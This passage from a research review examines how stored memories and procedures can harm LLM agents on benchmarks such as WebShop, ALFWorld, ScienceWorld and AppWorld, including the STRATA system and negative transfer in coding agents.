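Another of the researchers' tests suggests that such direct harm is enough to lower success. They had GPT-5.5 select good rules and added these to Anti-Persistence as a fixed set, so no stored rule could give rise to another. Success on WebShop still fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

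### Why the evidence for the loop is associational

Wang and colleagues looked for the loop itself by recording which stored rules the agent had seen during each run and which new rules came from that run. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it had a success rate at least five points below that of tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they checked, new rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than those without one. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

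Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. Suppose the agent often fails to place two objects. Every rule about two objects will then appear mostly in failed runs and be flagged, even if it is sound. New rules drawn from those runs will also be about two objects, so they will be flagged too, even if they inherited no error.

The flags are also noisy, because a rule needed only three uses to qualify. If other tasks succeed half the time, a harmless rule used three times has a 50% chance of appearing in at most one success, which is enough to flag it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish cause, and they lack the group sizes needed to judge the uncertainty.

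A direct test would plant a wrong rule in one copy of an agent's memory and a harmless rule in another, let both agents work for a while, then delete the planted rules and count how often a model writes the wrong one again. The researchers planted wrong rules in an AppWorld agent only to measure their immediate effect. The agent completed 23% of 30 tasks without rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with wrong ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task. Chen and colleagues found far more harm from misleading advice to web agents, so the effect of a wrong rule must depend heavily on the instruction it contains.

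### A procedure for the opposite goal

A correct procedure stored from a successful run can still cause the worst possible result. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case with Hermes, an open-source agent with its own memory. On ScienceWorld tasks to find a living thing, Hermes scored −100 running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 on the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An agent without memory solved these tasks. According to Zhu and colleagues, Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal and carried it out word for word.

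They don't name the procedure or print the run. ScienceWorld also has tasks to find a non-living thing, so a procedure for one of those is the likeliest candidate. On that assumption, the failure would unfold like this:

1. The agent receives the task of finding a living thing. It has to select the thing with the command "focus on" and then move it to a box.
2. The memory system looks for similar past tasks. The description of the non-living task differs by a single prefix, so its procedure ranks near the top.
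3. The prompt now contains exact steps that once worked, such as going to the kitchen and focusing on the table.
4. The agent copies the steps and focuses on the table.
5. The simulator ends the task with a negative score, as Lee and colleagues note it can when an agent focuses on the wrong object.

Unlike a wrong turn in ALFWorld, this error is permanent, because the first wrong action of this kind ends the task.

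None of the filters described so far would reliably have removed the procedure. It was valid for its original task, so a success check would have kept it, and opening the source run would have confirmed that it worked. The agent had to notice that its current task had a different goal.

STRATA, the memory system that Zhu and colleagues propose, addresses this in two ways. Its similarity score includes a comparison of tags for the operation and the object:

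score = 0.40 · content + 0.25 · purpose + 0.30 · tags + 0.05 · shared words.

If no stored item scores at least 0.35, the agent gets no memory at all. This threshold is too low to stop a near match. Suppose that the living and non-living tasks score 0.95 on content and purpose and 0.8 on shared words, and that they share one of three tags. The total is 0.38 + 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.76. (The inputs are invented.)

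STRATA also links procedures with opposite operations. When it retrieves one of them, it shows the other too, with a warning not to confuse them. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, these links raised STRATA's average on 23 ScienceWorld tasks from 78.7 to 96.7. Without them, it did slightly worse than an agent with no memory, which averaged 80.6.

However, the program recognises only two pairs of opposites (heating and cooling, creating and deleting), so the warnings would not cover living and non-living things. An average of 96.7 over three runs allows at most one score of −100, so STRATA almost entirely avoided penalties of that size, but the published results don't show that the links prevented this failure.

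Hermes also did worse than the agent without memory on AppWorld. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Hermes completed 30.4% of the standard tasks, while the agent without memory completed 62.8%. Zhu and colleagues take this as further evidence that memory hurts performance. However, Hermes is a complete agent framework and may differ from the simple ReAct agent in other ways. Running Hermes with its memory switched off would show how much of the gap comes from memory.

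### Negative transfer in coding agents

Kim and colleagues looked for the same kind of harm in their coding agent, which received memories only from other benchmarks. They examined tasks that the agent solved without memories but failed with them, and sorted the causes of failure into three groups.

- **Misleading resemblance:** the memory looks similar to the task but has a different structure, so the agent starts from false assumptions.
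- **False confidence from checks:** the agent runs the superficial tests that a memory recommends, takes them as proof and misses the actual requirements.
- **Misapplied good practice:** the agent follows a familiar routine that conflicts with what the new task asks for.

In one example of a misapplied pattern, the agent carried over a way of writing files in R to a C++ task, where it didn't work. Kim and colleagues don't report how many failures fell into each group. They also compared single outcomes, without reruns like those Lee and colleagues used, so some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

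False confidence is hard to prevent because the same kind of memory also helped the most. When memory turned a failure into a success, it mostly supplied general working habits, such as inspecting the code first, making small changes and testing them. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of these successes. In one case, the agent learned from a programming contest to write quick tests, which helped it fix a bug in a large software project, but the same habit can give false reassurance on another task.

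In another pair of cases, one agent received a full stored run and another received a more abstract insight. The stored run, about predicting house prices, contained a command that had failed because a software library had renamed one of its options. The agent that received this run failed its new task. Kim and colleagues blame blind copying, though the printed excerpt shows only that the agent planned to use the run as a guide to its first steps. The insight, also drawn from house-price work, omitted the failed command but included advice to adapt to changes in libraries. The agent that received it succeeded.

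Kim and colleagues also tried to prevent bad matches before the task began. In one version, a model picked the three most useful memories from 20 candidates, and in another it rewrote the retrieved memories to suit the task. On three benchmarks, the agent solved 59.8% of tasks with the first method and 60.8% with the second. Both results were better than using no memories (58.4%) but worse than simply giving the agent the most similar ones (63.0%). The researchers suggest that a model can't easily predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need later.
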